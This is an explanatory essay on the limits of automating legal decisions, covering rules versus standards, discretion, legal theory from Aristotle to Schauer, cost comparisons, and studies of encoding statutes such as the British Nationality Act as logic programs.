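# Enforcing law as written and deciding what law should say: the limits of automated rule enforcement and the place of human judgment

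## Rules, discretion and automation: the basic distinctions

Automated rule enforcement is the use of software to apply the law to particular people, for example to grant a benefit, issue a fine or raise a debt. Governments have long used simple programs for this. Newer software can also estimate risks from past data and work directly on the text of a statute, so agencies now consider it for decisions that once needed an official's judgment. How much they can automate depends partly on how well the software performs and partly on who holds the legal power to decide.

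*Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), a Human Technology Institute submission to an Australian Senate committee, gives the example of a law that pays a benefit to citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty. An official can check citizenship by searching a database, and a computer can usually run the same search faster and at least as accurately. But no database lists the people who would be at risk of poverty without the payment. An official has to judge how likely poverty is from the claimant's income, rent, debts and health, and two careful officials could disagree about the same file.

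### Four questions in one claim

Give the claimant some detail: she works part time, has few savings and lives rent-free with her sister.

An official of the benefits agency normally has to establish the facts: whether she is a citizen, what she earns and whether the sister will let her stay. In many systems a tribunal can look at the facts again on appeal. The database entry on her citizenship is only evidence, and may be wrong, unless the law makes the entry itself the test, in which case it settles the matter.

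Under the law, free housing from a relative might count against a risk of poverty, or the official might have to ignore it because the sister could change her mind tomorrow. The official decides this first, but a court has the last word on what the statute means. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, explains that a court does not typically consider the merits of an official's decision. The court asks whether the process was fair, whether the official stayed within the legal limits of the power, and whether the result fell within the range of reasonable responses. Judges can therefore correct an official who misread "poverty" and still let stand a finding about this claimant that they would not have made themselves.

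Even when the facts and the breach are clear, an enforcement agency must decide whether to act. Suppose the claimant later fails to report a pay rise and receives $300 too much. The agency has to choose whether to recover the money, prosecute her or let the matter go. Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disability, has a similar arrangement for debts, though a debt need not involve any wrongdoing. According to the Australian Government's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), the scheme's agency must tell a participant that a debt exists and why, allow 28 days for a response, and then give notice of whether it intends to recover the money. It may waive debts under $500 that would cost too much to collect.

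The legislature decides what the law should say. If the poverty condition is too vague, or unfair to people with generous relatives, Parliament could replace it with an income limit. An official who finds the condition harsh has no power to rewrite it. The legislature often hands part of its authority to a minister or agency, called a delegated rule-maker. The NDIS changes include a power to make rules on when another scheme counts as compensating an injured person, and every state and territory must agree to those rules. Legal theorists dispute how sharp the line is between applying law and making it, because it can be unclear whether a general word covers a particular case. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of general words their open texture.

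### Rules, standards and discretion

The citizenship condition is a rule and the poverty condition is a standard. A rule fixes its conditions in advance. Korobkin's *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (2000) gives the example of a 65 mph speed limit, which a driver doing 66 has broken regardless of anything else about the journey. A standard gets its content when someone applies it. If the law requires drivers to go "no faster than is reasonable", a court has to consider the road, the weather and the traffic to decide whether a driver complied. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) treats the essential difference as whether the law gets its content before or after people act.

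The timing also determines how the work is divided between writing the law and applying it. Lawmakers must think through many situations to write a good rule, but each case is then easy to decide. A standard takes less work to write and more to apply. Korobkin concludes that rules suit disputes that recur often in the same form, while standards suit disputes that are rare or vary a great deal. Benefit claims fit this scheme badly because they arrive in huge numbers and claimants' circumstances vary a great deal.

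Most law falls between pure rules and pure standards. In Korobkin's account, a speed limit becomes more like a standard if judges sometimes excuse a driver who is rushing a sick friend to hospital. A duty on landlords to provide "habitable" apartments becomes more like a rule once courts treat an earlier ruling, that an apartment without heating is uninhabitable, as settling every later case about heating. A list of factors also makes a standard more like a rule, but only up to a point. When the NDIS agency decides whether a support is "reasonable and necessary", it must consider factors including value for money, whether the support works and what families can provide, but the list does not specify how much weight each factor should get.

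Weighing of that kind is evaluative judgment, which means reaching a finding that can be reached only by balancing considerations. Discretion is the power to choose between lawful outcomes. If the benefit law added that the agency "may" pay an advance to a claimant in hardship, an official who found hardship could lawfully pay the advance or decline to.

Official documents often use the word "discretion" for both. Brennan and colleagues call the poverty condition discretionary. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, lists four kinds of statutory wording that may create discretion:

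- a range of options for the decision-maker to choose between
- the word "may"
- a broad test, such as whether someone is a "fit and proper person"
- a requirement that the decision-maker reach a "state of satisfaction" about some condition

In the narrower vocabulary, the "fit and proper person" test calls for evaluative judgment rather than discretion. The difference matters when testing software. An official who finds that the claimant is at risk of poverty has to pay her, so a program's output can at least in principle be compared with a right answer, even if people disagree about what it is. Where the law gives a true discretion, paying and refusing can both be lawful, so there is no single right answer to compare the output with.

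Enforcement discretion is the choice whether to act on a known violation. A police officer uses it when giving a warning to a driver stopped for doing 53 in a 50 zone. An agency makes a closely related choice earlier, when it only suspects a breach and decides whether to investigate. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts Australia's federal legislation, includes the decision to start an investigation among those that involve judgment.

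### Three kinds of software

OPC uses "automated decision making" broadly, to include programs that only recommend an outcome, summarise a file or match data. In the narrow sense, an automated decision is an outcome with legal effect that software produces with no person meaningfully involved in that case. Agencies can use three kinds of software for any of these tasks, and can combine them in one system.

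In a system of **fixed rules**, a programmer reads the law and turns it into conditions and formulas, which the program applies to every case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman gives the example of a system that calculates a rate of payment from a formula in legislation. The citizenship condition suits this method. For the poverty condition, the programmer has to substitute something measurable, such as an income below $600 a week after rent. That line of code determines what the law requires for every claimant before any of them has applied. If Parliament never chose $600, the programmer has come close to deciding what the law should say.

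Brennan and colleagues object that programs of this sort flatten individual characteristics and cannot take account of unusual ones. A claimant's circumstances affect the result only if the programmer anticipated them. Miller, in *A New 'Machinery of Government'*, writing as Ombudsman of New South Wales, expects mistakes in translating law into code to remain the most common source of unlawful conduct when public bodies automate. Such a mistake can repeat across a whole caseload, and no single claimant is well placed to notice it. Similarly, a program that issues a penalty for each violation it detects will continue to do so until someone writes in an exception, such as a minimum debt, which then applies to everyone.

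To build **statistical models trained on past cases**, developers choose an outcome to predict and supply records of those cases. A training process then finds patterns in the records that predict the outcome, so nobody writes the conditions for a decision. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, notes that these algorithms do not attach explanatory power to particular variables, which makes it hard to say why a given case came out as it did.

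For the benefit claim, a model might put the claimant's chance of falling below a poverty line within a year at 40 percent. A similar estimate would be little use for the citizenship condition, since a person who is probably a citizen may not be one. Even for poverty, someone has to interpret the statute by choosing the line, the period and the percentage that counts as "at risk". Coglianese points out that learning algorithms need a goal in precise mathematical terms, and suggests that this could push legislatures to state their aims more clearly. To predict poverty, a model has to learn from records of what later happened to claimants, because a model that learns from officials' past decisions will predict what officials would decide, including the effects of their habits and prejudices.

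Agencies already use algorithmic tools to decide where to look for violations. Coglianese notes that the US tax authority and securities regulator use them to help detect fraud, and Sales mentions a British welfare department that used an opaque algorithm to choose which benefit claims to investigate. A high score from such a tool does not show whether a proven breach deserves a penalty.

**Language models that read legal text.** A language model is also a statistical model, but it learns mainly from a very large body of general text and accepts ordinary sentences as input. An agency can give the model the statute, the agency's own guidance and the claimant's letters, and ask whether the claimant meets the poverty condition, without first converting "at risk of poverty" into an income figure. If a letter mentions the sister, she can affect the answer even though no programmer planned for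 her.

This flexibility makes it harder to see which of the four questions the software is answering. A language model can extract earnings from a payslip, apply the condition to them, recommend leniency over an unreported pay rise and draft a better statute, all in the same fluent prose. A fixed program's interpretation of the law is written in code that a lawyer and a programmer can inspect together, whereas a language model's interpretation may change with the wording of the request or with a new version of the model. The reasons a language model gives are not a reliable account of how it reached its answer, even if they sound like an official's.

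### Two objections to automated judgment

People who oppose automating the poverty condition may mean that a machine would judge it badly, or that a machine has no authority to judge it. They often make both objections together.

The objection about bad judgment is about what software is able to do. Sales says that AI is not well adapted, "certainly at the moment", to evaluative judgments such as whether a person is of good character. Brennan and colleagues say that systems relying on patterns in data can rarely give a nuanced assessment of an individual's circumstances. Tests can help assess these claims, at least where people agree on what a good decision looks like. The software can also be compared with the people who decide now. Coglianese cites a study of one US Social Security office in which the share of claims granted by each of the fifteen most active judges ranged from under 10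 percent to over 90 percent. The result of the comparison could differ among the three kinds of software, and could change when a better model comes out.

Whether a public body may automate a decision depends on what the law provides. Miller explains that Parliament gives a statutory function to a legal person, meaning a human being or an entity such as a statutory corporation, which can exercise powers and answer for them. On that view, an official cannot delegate the function to a computer system, because delegation means authorising someone or something else to exercise the power, and the system is not a legal person. Sales, more tentatively, warns public bodies not to assume that a power to act through human staff also covers software, and says they should first ask whether they have the legal power to decide in this way. OPC advises that a system which itself makes decisions under legislation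 needs express legislative authority, and that the legislation must nominate someone, by position or title, who bears ultimate responsibility.

A program could check citizenship without error and still lack legal authority, if the statute gives the decision to an official and doesn't mention computers. Parliament could also authorise a program that judges poverty badly. According to the Australian Government's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), Australia's disability insurance law now allows computer systems for some administrative tasks and requires details of certain arrangements to be published at least seven days before they start, but this permission is not evidence that a system works well.

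The two objections are easiest to confuse when an official stays nominally in charge. Administrative law forbids officials to fetter their discretion, which means applying a fixed policy without considering the individual case. Sales worries that officials will come to rely unthinkingly on an algorithm's result. If an official approves every recommendation unread, the decisions can be unlawful even when the recommendations are good, because the person to whom Parliament gave the discretion never exercised it.

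## Legal theory: why applying a rule can require deciding what it means

An income limit of $600 a week would be easy for a benefits agency to apply, but it would give the wrong result for some claimants. It would deny benefits to a man who earns $610 and spends half of it on medicine, and grant them to a woman who earns $590 and owns three houses. Lawyers and philosophers have long disagreed about what an official should do in such cases, and about whether an official who makes an exception is applying the law or changing it.

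### Aristotle on equity

Aristotle discussed this problem in the fourth century BC, in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He observes that people praise the law as just but also praise equity, the kind of fairness that departs from the letter of the law, and it seems that both can't be right. He answers that laws are universal, but on some subjects no universal statement is correct. A legislator therefore writes down what holds for the most part, knowing that it will sometimes go wrong. Aristotle attributes the error to the nature of practical affairs, not to the law or the legislator. When an exceptional case arises, an equitable judge corrects the omission by asking "what the legislator himself would have said had he been present". Aristotle compares this to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone.

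On this account, an official who pays the man with the medical bills is faithful to the legislator. But officials cannot ask the legislator, and two officials can honestly imagine different answers. Members of a modern parliament may also have voted for $600 for different reasons.

Aristotle adds that an equitable person takes less than his share even when the law is on his side. Similarly, an agency that waives a $300 overpayment finds no fault in the rule but chooses not to insist on its rights. This part of Aristotle's account is therefore closer to enforcement discretion than to interpretation.

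### No vehicles in the park

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is much less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane. Hart argued that general words must have some standard cases that nobody doubts, because otherwise people could not use them to communicate. He called the cases around this core of settled meaning the penumbra. They share some features with the standard case but lack others.

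Logic cannot settle a case in the penumbra. A judge could reason that no vehicle may enter the park, that a toy car is a vehicle, and that the toy car therefore may not enter. The argument is valid, but logic cannot establish that a toy car is a vehicle. As Hart puts it, "someone must take the responsibility of deciding" whether the word covers the case. He thought a good decision depends on some idea of what the law ought to be, such as a view of what the park rule is meant to achieve.

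Hart also describes a judge who avoids this choice. The judge notices that an ordinary car runs on land, carries a person and propels itself, and treats those three features as the definition of a vehicle everywhere. The judge must then ban an electric toy car and allow bicycles, whatever the consequences. A programmer who defines "vehicle" for a computer is in much the same position.

Hart thought that literal readings are sometimes justified. A court may decide that, in criminal law, it is fairer to use the meaning an ordinary person would think of first, even if this defeats some other aim. In 1931, for example, the US Supreme Court held that a statute against taking stolen vehicles across state lines did not cover an aeroplane.

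Hart's main opponents were the American legal realists of the 1930s, who emphasised how much freedom judges have. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) writes that Hart believed many of them had generalised from difficult appeals. People rarely go to court over a question with an obvious answer, so the published cases make law look less certain than it usually is. The same caution applies to benefit claims. Even the poverty condition has a core of clear cases, since a person with no income, savings or housing is plainly at risk of poverty. Legal theory cannot establish how many claims are that clear, because that is a factual question.

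Schauer separates several difficulties that people often lump together as "vagueness". Some legal wording has no clear core, such as a requirement to decide custody in the "best interests" of a child. Other wording is clear in most cases and unclear in some that a drafter can foresee. For example, a rule that drivers must use headlights after dark will lead to arguments about dusk. Open texture, in the strict sense, is the possibility that a perfectly clear word will become unclear when something unexpected happens. Hart took the idea from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. The philosopher J. L. Austin, writing in the same period, gave the example of a bird that passes every test for being a goldfinch and then explodes. A careful drafter can deal with dusk, and a programmer can ask the legislature whether a rule covers bicycles before the system goes live, but neither can provide for cases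 they have not foreseen.

### Fuller's truck

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought Hart was wrong about the easy cases too. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asks whether the rule would apply if local patriots wanted to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park. In ordinary speech a truck is a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule should keep out a war memorial. Fuller concludes that people rely on a rule's purpose even when they do not notice it. They exclude a noisy car "without thinking" because the answer is the same whether the rule is meant to keep the park quiet or to protect people on foot.

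His other example is a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest two men. One is a passenger who was waiting at 3 a.m. for a delayed train, sitting upright and snoring gently. The other had brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but had not yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger was asleep, but Fuller suggests that a judge could free him and fine the other man without being unfaithful to the law.

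Schauer considers the station the better example, because a truck that cannot move is arguably no longer a vehicle, while the passenger was certainly asleep. He also thinks Fuller's account of language undercuts Fuller's own case. The truck is a puzzle only because it is a vehicle, whatever the rule's purpose. If the patriots had wanted to plant poppies as their memorial, nobody would have thought the rule prohibited it. Words therefore have some meaning apart from the rule's purpose, and following that meaning sometimes leads to a bad result.

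Hart later conceded that a legal system could use a rule's purpose to work out which cases are clear. This narrowed his dispute with Fuller but did not end it. Fuller held that reading rules for their purpose is part of what makes something law, whereas Hart could treat it as optional for a legal system.

For software, the truck is a harder problem than the bicycle. A programmer can see in advance that bicycles are doubtful, but with the truck the definition works as intended and the output is still wrong. *Fundamental Limits on Automation of Legal Reasoning*, a short research note, gives the similar example of an ambulance. A rule-based system might ask only whether the thing is a vehicle and whether it is in the park. A human expert who heard the word "ambulance" would start looking for an exception. The system usually has no field for that word, and it cannot flag the answer as strange.

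The note adds that machine-learning tools may not have this limit. A language model may well suggest an exception for the ambulance, and the agency would then have to decide whether it wants a system that makes exceptions.

### Whether judges find answers or choose them

Hart thought that a judge in the penumbra exercises discretion. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied that this word covers several different things. Dworkin (1967), in *The Model of Rules*, explains them with the example of a sergeant who has to choose men for a patrol:

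- If the lieutenant says to take the five most experienced men, the sergeant has discretion in a weak sense, because it takes judgment to tell who they are.
- If no superior can review and reverse the sergeant's choice, the sergeant has discretion in another weak sense, that of having the last word.
- If the lieutenant says to take any five men, the sergeant has discretion in a strong sense, because no standard from above controls the choice.

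Applying a standard that requires judgment is close to what the previous section called evaluative judgment, and Dworkin's strong sense of discretion is close to discretion proper.

Dworkin accepted that judges have discretion in the weak senses but not in the strong sense. He argued that legal principles still bind the judge when the rules don't cover a case or would produce an outrageous result. His best-known example is *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case of 1889. Elmer Palmer had killed his grandfather, whose will left him property. As Schauer points out, the majority and the dissent agreed that the statute on wills, read literally, gave Palmer the property, but the majority refused to let him have it. Dworkin saw the court as applying a principle already part of the law, that nobody should profit from his own wrong. In his account, a rule either applies or does not, while a principle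 has weight, and the judge must balance it against other principles.

This matters to the people in the case. If Hart is right, the loser of a hard case loses because of a choice the judge made after the events. In Dworkin's view, the parties already have rights before the judge rules. An essay on his work in The New York Review of Books explains that the judge has a duty to determine which side has the stronger legal argument, even in a hard case. Christie (1968), in *The Model of Principles*, rejected both Dworkin's conclusion and the framework of rules and principles behind it. One difficulty is that conscientious judges can agree on the relevant principles and still give them different weights.

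Whether Hart or Dworkin is right, software's accuracy score on hard cases measures its agreement with whoever labelled them. On Hart's view, there is no legally correct answer about the toy car until someone with authority gives one, so a program can predict the ruling but cannot yet be right or wrong about the law. On Dworkin's view, a correct answer exists, but the only way to show that an answer is correct is to argue for it, so there is no answer key to check a program against.

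### The case for following the words

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, argues that setting aside a rule whenever it gives a bad result would amount to having no rules. Aristotle, Fuller and Dworkin can easily be read as showing that a good official should do this.

His account starts from the observation that rules are generalisations with reasons behind them. A legislature might set the minimum driving age at sixteen because it wants responsible drivers. The rule is over-inclusive because it excludes some fifteen-year-olds who would drive responsibly, and under-inclusive because it allows some forty-year-olds to drive badly. An official who treats the age limit as only a rule of thumb decides each case by the reason behind it, and gives the careful fifteen-year-old a licence. Another official refuses the licence because the limit is sixteen, even though the reason for the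 limit favours granting it.

Only the official who refuses is following a rule in Schauer's sense. When the rule and its reason lead to the same result, the official could have reached that result from the reason alone, so the rule makes a difference only when the two diverge. If officials drop the rule whenever that happens, they will decide exactly as they would have without it, so a rule must sometimes give the wrong result in order to be a rule.

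Appealing to a rule's purpose does not solve this problem because, as Schauer notes, a purpose has further purposes behind it. If an official may set aside the words "no vehicles" for the sake of quiet, it is hard to say why the official may not set aside quiet for whatever quiet was meant to achieve. An official has to treat something as fixed at some point.

Schauer describes American law as giving rules presumptive force, meaning that judges start from the rule and depart from it only for strong reasons. He also notes that some departures seem less serious than others. Letting a guide dog into a restaurant with a "no dogs" rule, for example, seems a smaller assertion of power than using the same rule to keep out bears and pigs.

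One reason to accept results that people know to be wrong is predictability. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that if government acts under rules fixed and announced beforehand, people can foresee how it will use its coercive powers and plan accordingly. A claimant who knows about the $600 limit can work out whether an extra shift will end her benefit. Hayek's argument supports automation only where people can find out what the rule is. If the threshold exists only in the agency's unpublished code, she can plan no better than if an official decided by instinct.

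Schauer thinks people often overstate the arguments from certainty and predictability, and he puts more weight on how rules distribute power. He imagines a police officer working under a rule that bars electronic surveillance without a court order, except in certain emergencies. The officer believes, perhaps correctly, that surveillance would do a great deal of good in a case outside those exceptions. Schauer would still be reluctant to let the officer make a new exception, because that would revise the rule, and the power to apply a rule does not include the power to revise it. Officials can also be mistaken about what would be best, and a legal system may accept some bad results to limit their power.

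A language model would be in a similar position to this officer if it noticed the ambulance. Being right that the rule gives a bad result does not by itself entitle it to depart from the rule. A fixed program cannot depart from the rule, which on Schauer's argument is sometimes an advantage. But replacing an official with a program can remove the person who would have noticed the bad result and reported it to those who can change the rule.

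Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, worried more about officials with too few rules. In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), he argued that much injustice to individuals happens where police, prosecutors and agencies make choices that no rule governs and no court reviews. He proposed that agencies confine discretion by setting boundaries, structure it by publishing their policies and giving reasons, and check it by having someone else review the decisions. He wanted to remove only unnecessary discretion, since fitting a decision to an individual often requires some.

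Software can tightly confine officials' discretion, but it does not automatically structure or check it. An agency that calculates debts by a secret formula and offers no reasons or review has left out most of what Davis asked for. He also objected to the pretence that police enforce every law, and wanted them to publish their policies on when they choose not to. An agency that adopts such policies must still avoid fettering its discretion. Field studies can partly answer whether anyone should instead try to enforce the law against every violation.

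### What rules and standards cost

Lawmakers also have a practical reason to prefer a rule in some areas and a standard in others. Kaplow compares the two by adding up the costs of writing the law, applying it and finding out what it requires. Suppose Parliament is choosing between the $600 limit and the poverty condition. Setting a good limit takes research and costs $500,000, while drafting the poverty condition costs $50,000. Checking a claim against the limit costs $20, while judging the risk of poverty costs $200 in an official's time.

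| | Income limit (rule) | Risk of poverty (standard) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the law | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Deciding each claim | $20 | $200 |
| Total for 1,000 claims | $520,000 | $250,000 |
| Total for 100,000 claims | $2.5 million | $20.05 million |

The rule costs $450,000 more to write and saves $180 on every claim, so it pays for itself after 2,500 claims.

Mistakes can change the result. Suppose the limit gives the wrong answer in 5 percent of claims and officials get 2 percent wrong. If each mistake does $1,000 of harm, mistakes add $50 to the average cost of a claim under the rule and $20 under the standard, and the break-even point rises to 3,000 claims. If each mistake does $10,000 of harm, the average claim costs $520 under the rule and $400 under the standard, so the rule is more expensive however many claims there are. High stakes can therefore favour a standard even when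 there are many claims, which would otherwise favour a rule. A benefit that keeps people housed has both high stakes and many claims.

Kaplow argues that rules don't have to be crude. Parliament could write a longer rule that takes account of rent, medicine and savings, if the extra accuracy justified the effort. He also considers the effort people need to learn the law before they act, which is usually less when its content is already fixed.

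Cheap software that could apply standards well would change this comparison. If a language model could judge the risk of poverty for $20 a claim and make no more mistakes than officials, the standard in this example would be cheaper however many claims there were. Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, quotes a similar prediction by the law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, who expect a new form of law with the benefits of both rules and standards and the drawbacks of neither. The claimant would still have trouble planning, unless she could ask the model in advance and rely on its answer. The calculation also leaves out who has the right to decide.

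### Rules for applying rules

Some philosophical arguments seem to show that no machine could ever judge whether a case falls under a rule. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant described judgment as the ability to tell whether something falls under a rule. He argued that further rules cannot replace this ability, because applying them would also take judgment. He observed that a judge can know many excellent legal rules and still misapply them.

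Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains an example of the same difficulty. A teacher asks a pupil to keep adding two. The pupil continues correctly to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. He sincerely believes that he has gone on in the same way, even when the teacher objects. The teacher can explain further, but the pupil might misunderstand that explanation as well.

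This regress limits what explicit code can do. A programmer might define a vehicle as a means of transport that moves on land under its own power. Someone then has to decide whether a child's ride-on toy is a means of transport, and a definition of "means of transport" will raise the same kind of question. A computer doesn't need a further rule to run a line of code, but somebody still has to decide what to enter in a box marked "vehicle: yes/no". This does little harm when a clock or a speed camera can supply the input, but when the box is marked "at risk of poverty", the person filling it in has to solve the whole legal problem before the program starts.

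The argument does not show that the judge has to be human, because it applies to anyone who follows rules. If it ruled out judgment by machines, it would rule out judgment by people too. People avoid the regress because they learn concepts from more than definitions. Kant thought that examples sharpen judgment, and Wittgenstein emphasised training in a shared practice. A trained model also learns from examples, so an image classifier can pick out the vehicles in a photograph without being given a definition of "vehicle".

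Although the classifier is a computer program carrying out explicit arithmetic, its arithmetic is not a rule about vehicles. The cells in a judge's brain also follow physical laws, and nobody thinks of those laws as the judge's definition of a vehicle.

Wittgenstein's example of the pupil gives a reason for caution about trained models. Many ways of continuing a series fit the same early examples, so a model that matches officials on thousands of old claims may disagree with them on an unusual new one. People can also disagree with each other, but their shared way of life makes some continuations seem natural to nearly all of them. Experiments are needed to find out how often models and people disagree in legal cases.

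Following a rule also has a social side. Schauer mentions that umpires in baseball's two major leagues used to call strikes differently under the same written rules. An American League umpire who used the National League's strike zone would have faced criticism or sanctions from the league. A model could learn to call strikes as either league does, but learning the pattern is different from being accountable to others for following it.

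### Who has to answer for the decision

Even if a model judged the risk of poverty as well as a good official does, people could still object that it lacks the authority to decide. They could argue that a government owes reasons to the people it affects, that someone must answer for the decision, and that the power to make it must be legitimate.

Pasquale defends human decision-makers mainly by arguing that due process depends on communication people can understand, and that a responsible person must put the reasons for a decision into words. Some supporters of legal automation hope to free the law from the failings of individual people. Pasquale considers a red-light camera that fines drivers and deducts the money from their bank accounts, with no right of appeal. No official's bias affects the fine, but he replies that responsibility has only moved from judges and regulators to the people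 who write the software.

A refused claimant needs reasons in order to correct a mistake about her sister, decide whether to appeal, or accept the result. A language model can write her a clear letter, but the letter would not satisfy Pasquale if nobody took responsibility for it. An official who gives a reason is committed to it. If the same official reached the opposite result in a similar case last week, the claimant can point this out, and the official has to explain the difference or admit an error. Officials sometimes make up their reasons after deciding, but the claimant can still hold them to the reasons they gave.

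Answerability also requires someone who can bear the consequences. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, points out that sanctions neither motivate nor affect AI systems. He also argues that autonomous AI is starting to escape the law altogether, because the categories of legal and illegal do not fit what it does. That conclusion is hard to apply to an ordinary benefits agency, because a court can quash the agency's decision and a minister can dismiss the official in charge, even though a court cannot punish the model. The more mundane danger is that the official says the software decided, the developer says the agency chose the settings, and the claimant finds nobody who accepts responsibility.

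Legitimacy matters most in Hart's penumbra, where deciding a case also settles a small piece of policy. A democracy can accept an official's choice about toy cars because the legislature gave that choice to an identifiable office and can take it back. When a trained model makes the choice, the answer depends partly on training data and design decisions by people no legislature appointed. Parliament could still give the model legal power to decide, and opponents would then have to argue that Parliament should not have done so.

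None of these arguments requires a person in every case. Pasquale accepts that a chatbot can issue a fishing licence, and notes that even the keenest supporters of legal automation do not want robot judges imposing prison sentences. For cases between these extremes, he prefers software that assists lawyers to software that replaces them. Under this approach, an agency could automate the citizenship check and leave the poverty condition to an official, as long as someone can correct the database.

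The main reply is that human judgment is often much worse than its defenders suggest. In Coglianese's example, Social Security judges in one office differed enormously in how many claims they granted. Pasquale himself cites Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan's finding that judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after a prominent college football team in the state unexpectedly lost. Sherwin, in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, discusses research suggesting that judges who face a concrete dispute are prone to several cognitive biases. These biases also make them less reliable when they use the dispute to set a rule for later cases.

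This evidence strongly undercuts the assumption that human decisions are careful. It does not show that software would do better, since a model trained on those judges' sentences could learn their habits. Nor does it give a model authority to decide cases, since a judge's mistakes do not entitle a bystander, however capable, to take over. It does weaken the argument from reasons, because a written explanation is worth less to a juvenile if the sentence depended on a football result, which the judge may not realize.

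Models have one practical advantage here, because an agency can run the same claim through a model many times, changing only the claimant's name or the day of the week, and see whether the result changes. Nobody can test a judge this way, because the judge would remember the first hearing. An official could use such tests to find patterns that neither the claimant nor a colleague would notice, and still make the decision herself. To meet Pasquale's condition, though, she would have to be able to defend the result in her own words, including to a claimant who asks why living with a sister counted against him.

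## Studies of turning legislation into computer code

Researchers call rewriting a statute as code "encoding" and the person who does it a "coder". The idea goes back at least to 1957, when the American legal scholar Layman Allen proposed that drafters use symbolic logic to find ambiguities in legal documents. Legal theory suggests that coders will face choices the text doesn't settle. Studies of encoding can show how often this happens and how much the choices change the results.

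### From a sentence to a program

Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability by design*, divide the work into three phases. The coder translates the legal text into rules, translates realistic scenarios into the same notation, and then runs the scenarios. If the program's answer differs from the one the coder would have given, the coder has to recheck the encoding.

One of their examples is a traffic rule that forbids U-turns at traffic lights unless there is a "U-turn Permitted" sign. A coder starts by separating the conditions (being at traffic lights, making a U-turn) from the exception (the sign). Each term then needs a definition that available data can satisfy, and the program needs to know which rule wins when both apply. For a system that watches cars by camera, the result might look like this:

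```
at_lights = car is within 20 metres of a traffic light    (choice A)
u_turn    = car ends up facing the opposite way           (choice B)
sign      = the city's list shows a sign at this junction (choice C)

GENERAL RULE: if at_lights and u_turn, then FORBIDDEN
EXCEPTION:    if at_lights and u_turn and sign, then PERMITTED
ORDER:        the exception beats the general rule        (choice D)
NO DATA:      if the junction is not on the list,
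              treat sign as false                         (choice E)
```

The sentence is about as simple as law gets, but the coder still had to choose a meaning at five points:

- Choice A: The rule doesn't mention 20 metres. Another coder might measure from the stop line, or ignore lights that are switched off.
- Choice B: A three-point turn also leaves the car facing the opposite way. Whether it is a U-turn depends on whether the word describes the result or the manoeuvre.
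- Choice C: The city's list can differ from the street. If a storm knocks the sign down, the program will go on permitting U-turns that drivers have no reason to think are legal.
- Choice D: The word "unless" makes the order clear here. But a police officer may wave a driver through, and the coder has to find the rule on police directions in other legislation or leave it out.
- Choice E: A gap in the data counts against the driver. The coder could have sent these cases to a person instead.

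Testing catches some mistakes because it compares the program with the coder's own reading of the rule. If she thinks three-point turns are lawful and the program forbids one, she will notice and change the definition. But if she believes that "at traffic lights" means within 20 metres, no scenario she writes will show that a court would disagree. Cristani and colleagues also point out that coders leave out conditions that seem too obvious to write down, such as that a ban on running in a quiet area does not apply to someone in a wheelchair.

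### The British Nationality Act

The best-known early attempt began at Imperial College London in 1983. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) translated a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic that can run in the programming language Prolog. A Prolog programmer writes rules of the form "A if B and C", and the computer works backwards from a conclusion to the facts that would prove it. The Act suited this approach because it consists largely of definitions and no court had yet interpreted it.

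The first subsection of the British Nationality Act 1981 makes a person born in the United Kingdom a citizen if either parent was a citizen or settled there at the time. "The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program" translates this almost word for word into code. To determine whether someone is a citizen, the program prompts the user for the person's date and place of birth and the same details about the parents. It can then display the chain of rules it used to reach its answer.

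The team repeatedly had to rewrite earlier rules to accommodate later parts of the Act. The third subsection applies only to people who are not citizens under the first two, so the program had to record when each person became a citizen and under which subsection. The Act does not specify when citizenship begins, so the team assumed that most children become citizens at birth and that abandoned infants become citizens when someone finds them, since their time of birth may be unknown. The team acknowledged that the second assumption only approximates the Act, which treats such an infant as having met the ordinary conditions at birth.

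Abandoned infants also exposed a deeper problem. Under the Act, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog normally treats anything it cannot prove as false. This works well for most exceptions, because it is reasonable to assume that an exception doesn't apply if nobody can show that it does. For the infant it gives the wrong result:

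1. Nobody knows who the parents are, so the program cannot prove that either of them qualifies.
2. It therefore concludes that neither of them qualifies.
3. It takes this as showing the contrary, and refuses citizenship.

The rule exists to protect exactly this child. The team worked around the problem by having the program ask the user the question about the parents, but only once both had been identified, a solution they called not entirely satisfactory. They also noticed that if the parents turned up years later and did not qualify, the logic would take away the child's citizenship. The drafters do not seem to have anticipated this, and the Act makes no provision for it.

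For vague conditions such as "good character", the program assumed the condition was met and included it in the answer, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. Sergot and colleagues found less ambiguity than they had expected, and they could usually tell which meaning was intended.

The legal scholar Philip Leith replied that the team was confused about the legal process and what logic programming could contribute to it, and he suspected the same mistake in other fields where they claimed success. He doubted that legal rules have a clear meaning apart from how courts and officials use them. If he was right, an Act that no court had interpreted was a misleadingly easy test.

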